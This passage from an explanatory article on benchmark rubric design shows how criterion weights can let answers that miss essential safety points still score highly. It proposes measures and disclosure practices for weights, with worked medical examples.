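Here gᵢ is the difference between criterion i's rank by weight and its rank by CVR. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means less essential criteria tend to have larger weights.

Failure score retention is the highest score an answer can get if it fails one essential criterion and does everything else right:

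failure score retention = the largest value of 1 − |wᵢ| / (P + Q) among the essential criteria

P is the sum of the positive weights and Q is the total size of the penalties. Including Q raises the result for rubrics like HealthBench's. For the insulin question, P is 22 and Q is 10. An answer that omits only the safety instructions, which are worth 7 points, gets 0.68 under HealthBench's scoring and 1 − 7/32, or 0.78, under this formula.

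Here is an invented rubric for a user with chest pain, with votes from a panel of five:

| Criterion | Weight | Votes for "essential" | CVR | Rank by weight | Rank by CVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains possible causes | 4 | 2 | −0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Says to call an ambulance | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Says not to drive to hospital | 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Has clear headings | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 4 |

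The squared differences in rank add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6, so ordering calibration is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4. The ambulance and driving criteria are essential, and the driving criterion has the smaller weight, so failure score retention is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

If the builder gives the ambulance criterion 4 points, driving 3, causes 2 and headings 1, ordering calibration rises to a perfect 1. But an answer that meets the other three criteria and never mentions an ambulance would still score 0.6. Weights of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 would also give an ordering calibration of 1, because the measure depends only on the order of the weights.

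Aich and colleagues applied both measures to 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half came from GDPval, which covers professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line tasks. In 12 rubrics, the panel gave every criterion the same ratio, so there was no order to compare. Ordering calibration averaged 0.195 across the other 48 and was negative in 10 of them. Failure score retention averaged 0.95 across all 60.

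The first result would be more alarming if the panel had been human. GPT-5.5 invented five specialists for each task, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic, and voted in their roles, so the negative values in 10 of 48 rubrics show that human experts and a language model disagreed about priorities. The experts may have been right, but someone would need to repeat the vote with real specialists to find out.

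The 0.95 mostly reflects the length of the rubrics. They seem to average about 15 criteria, since deleting half the criteria removed 7.3 per rubric. With equal weights, a 15-criterion rubric would have a failure score retention of 0.93. In a rubric with 20 essential criteria, no choice of weights can bring the retention below 0.95. Builders who want a lower figure need a cap or a veto.

The researchers also deliberately damaged rubrics by moving weight from essential criteria to the others. At the mildest level of damage, ordering calibration fell from 0.19 to −0.52 and failure score retention rose from 0.956 to 0.974. These two measures were bound to change somewhat, because the same votes determined both which weights to move and how to score the result. A more informative result is that 16 of the 17 other measures of rubric quality did not change, because they use only the text of the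 criteria. A reviewer who checks only the wording will likewise miss bad weights.

A builder can do a rough version of this test by hand. In one of the paper's examples, a memo recommends whether to freeze a project. The bad rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, one reported figure and the headings, but only 1 for the right recommendation, so a memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15/16. The better rubric gives the recommendation 5 of its 9 points, so a memo with the same mistake scores at most 4/9.

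### What to disclose

Readers can repeat most of these tests if the builder publishes enough detail. The table lists what the builder should report with a rubric score, and its examples use invented expert answers for models A and B.

| What to publish | Example | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The question asked | "How much is raising safety from 90% to 98% worth, compared with raising helpfulness from 60% to 80%?" | Treating ratings of importance as exchange rates |
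| Who answered, and when | Twelve physicians, before anyone saw the results | Weights that represent one person's view, or that someone chose to favour a model |
| The range of each criterion | 90% to 98% on safety, 60% to 80% on helpfulness | Weights that don't fit the scale of the scores |
| The spread of answers | Safety weights on raw pass rates from 0.5 to 0.9, with an average of 0.7 | An average that hides disagreement about the winner |
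| The number of criteria for each goal | One each | Extra weight from splitting or overlap |
| Scores by criterion | A: 98% and 60%. B: 90% and 80% | A total that hides a serious weakness |
| Break-even weights | A and B tie at a safety weight of 0.71 | A ranking that depends on a disputed weight |

Builders should also publish the full scoring formula, including penalties, vetoes and lower limits, since these can change the ranking even when the weights stay the same. Weng and colleagues propose a similar "Judge Card" for judges, which lists the overall score, its components, the judge's settings and the test date.

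### Separate scores or one total

A builder who publishes scores by criterion could leave out the total, and there is a good case for doing so, because very different models can have nearly the same total. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to find mistakes in medical reasoning. Two of them scored 86.6 and 86.4 overall. The first caught 75.7% of the wrong steps and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the flawless pieces of reasoning, while the second caught 83.0% and raised false alarms on 6.0%. A hospital worried about missed errors might well prefer the second, but could not identify it from the totals.

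Another option is to let readers set the weights. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models. About 30% of the prompts were about software development and AI, so those subjects carried much of the weight in the overall ranking. They built an interface where users choose and weight the types of prompt they care about and see how the ranking changes. In a trial, ten practitioners used it to examine how their priorities affected the ranking.

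But someone who has to choose one model still has to weigh the scores. If the builder doesn't do it, the reader will, perhaps by counting how many criteria each model wins, which is a crude form of uniform weighting. Readers who set their own weights can make the same mistakes as experts, such as ignoring ranges. Separate scores usually contain weights too, because each is an average over narrower criteria or types of prompt. A developer who uses a rubric to train a model also generally needs a single number.

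There is a strong case for always publishing separate scores, but a weak one for publishing nothing else. If one model dominates, or every plausible weight gives the same winner, a total does no harm and saves readers time. If the break-even weight falls within the range of experts' answers, the builder can give a conditional result instead of a single ranking. For A and B, the builder would recommend A if preventing one unsafe answer is worth accepting more than 2.5 extra unhelpful ones, and B otherwise. A clinic and a homework website could then use the same published scores to choose different models.
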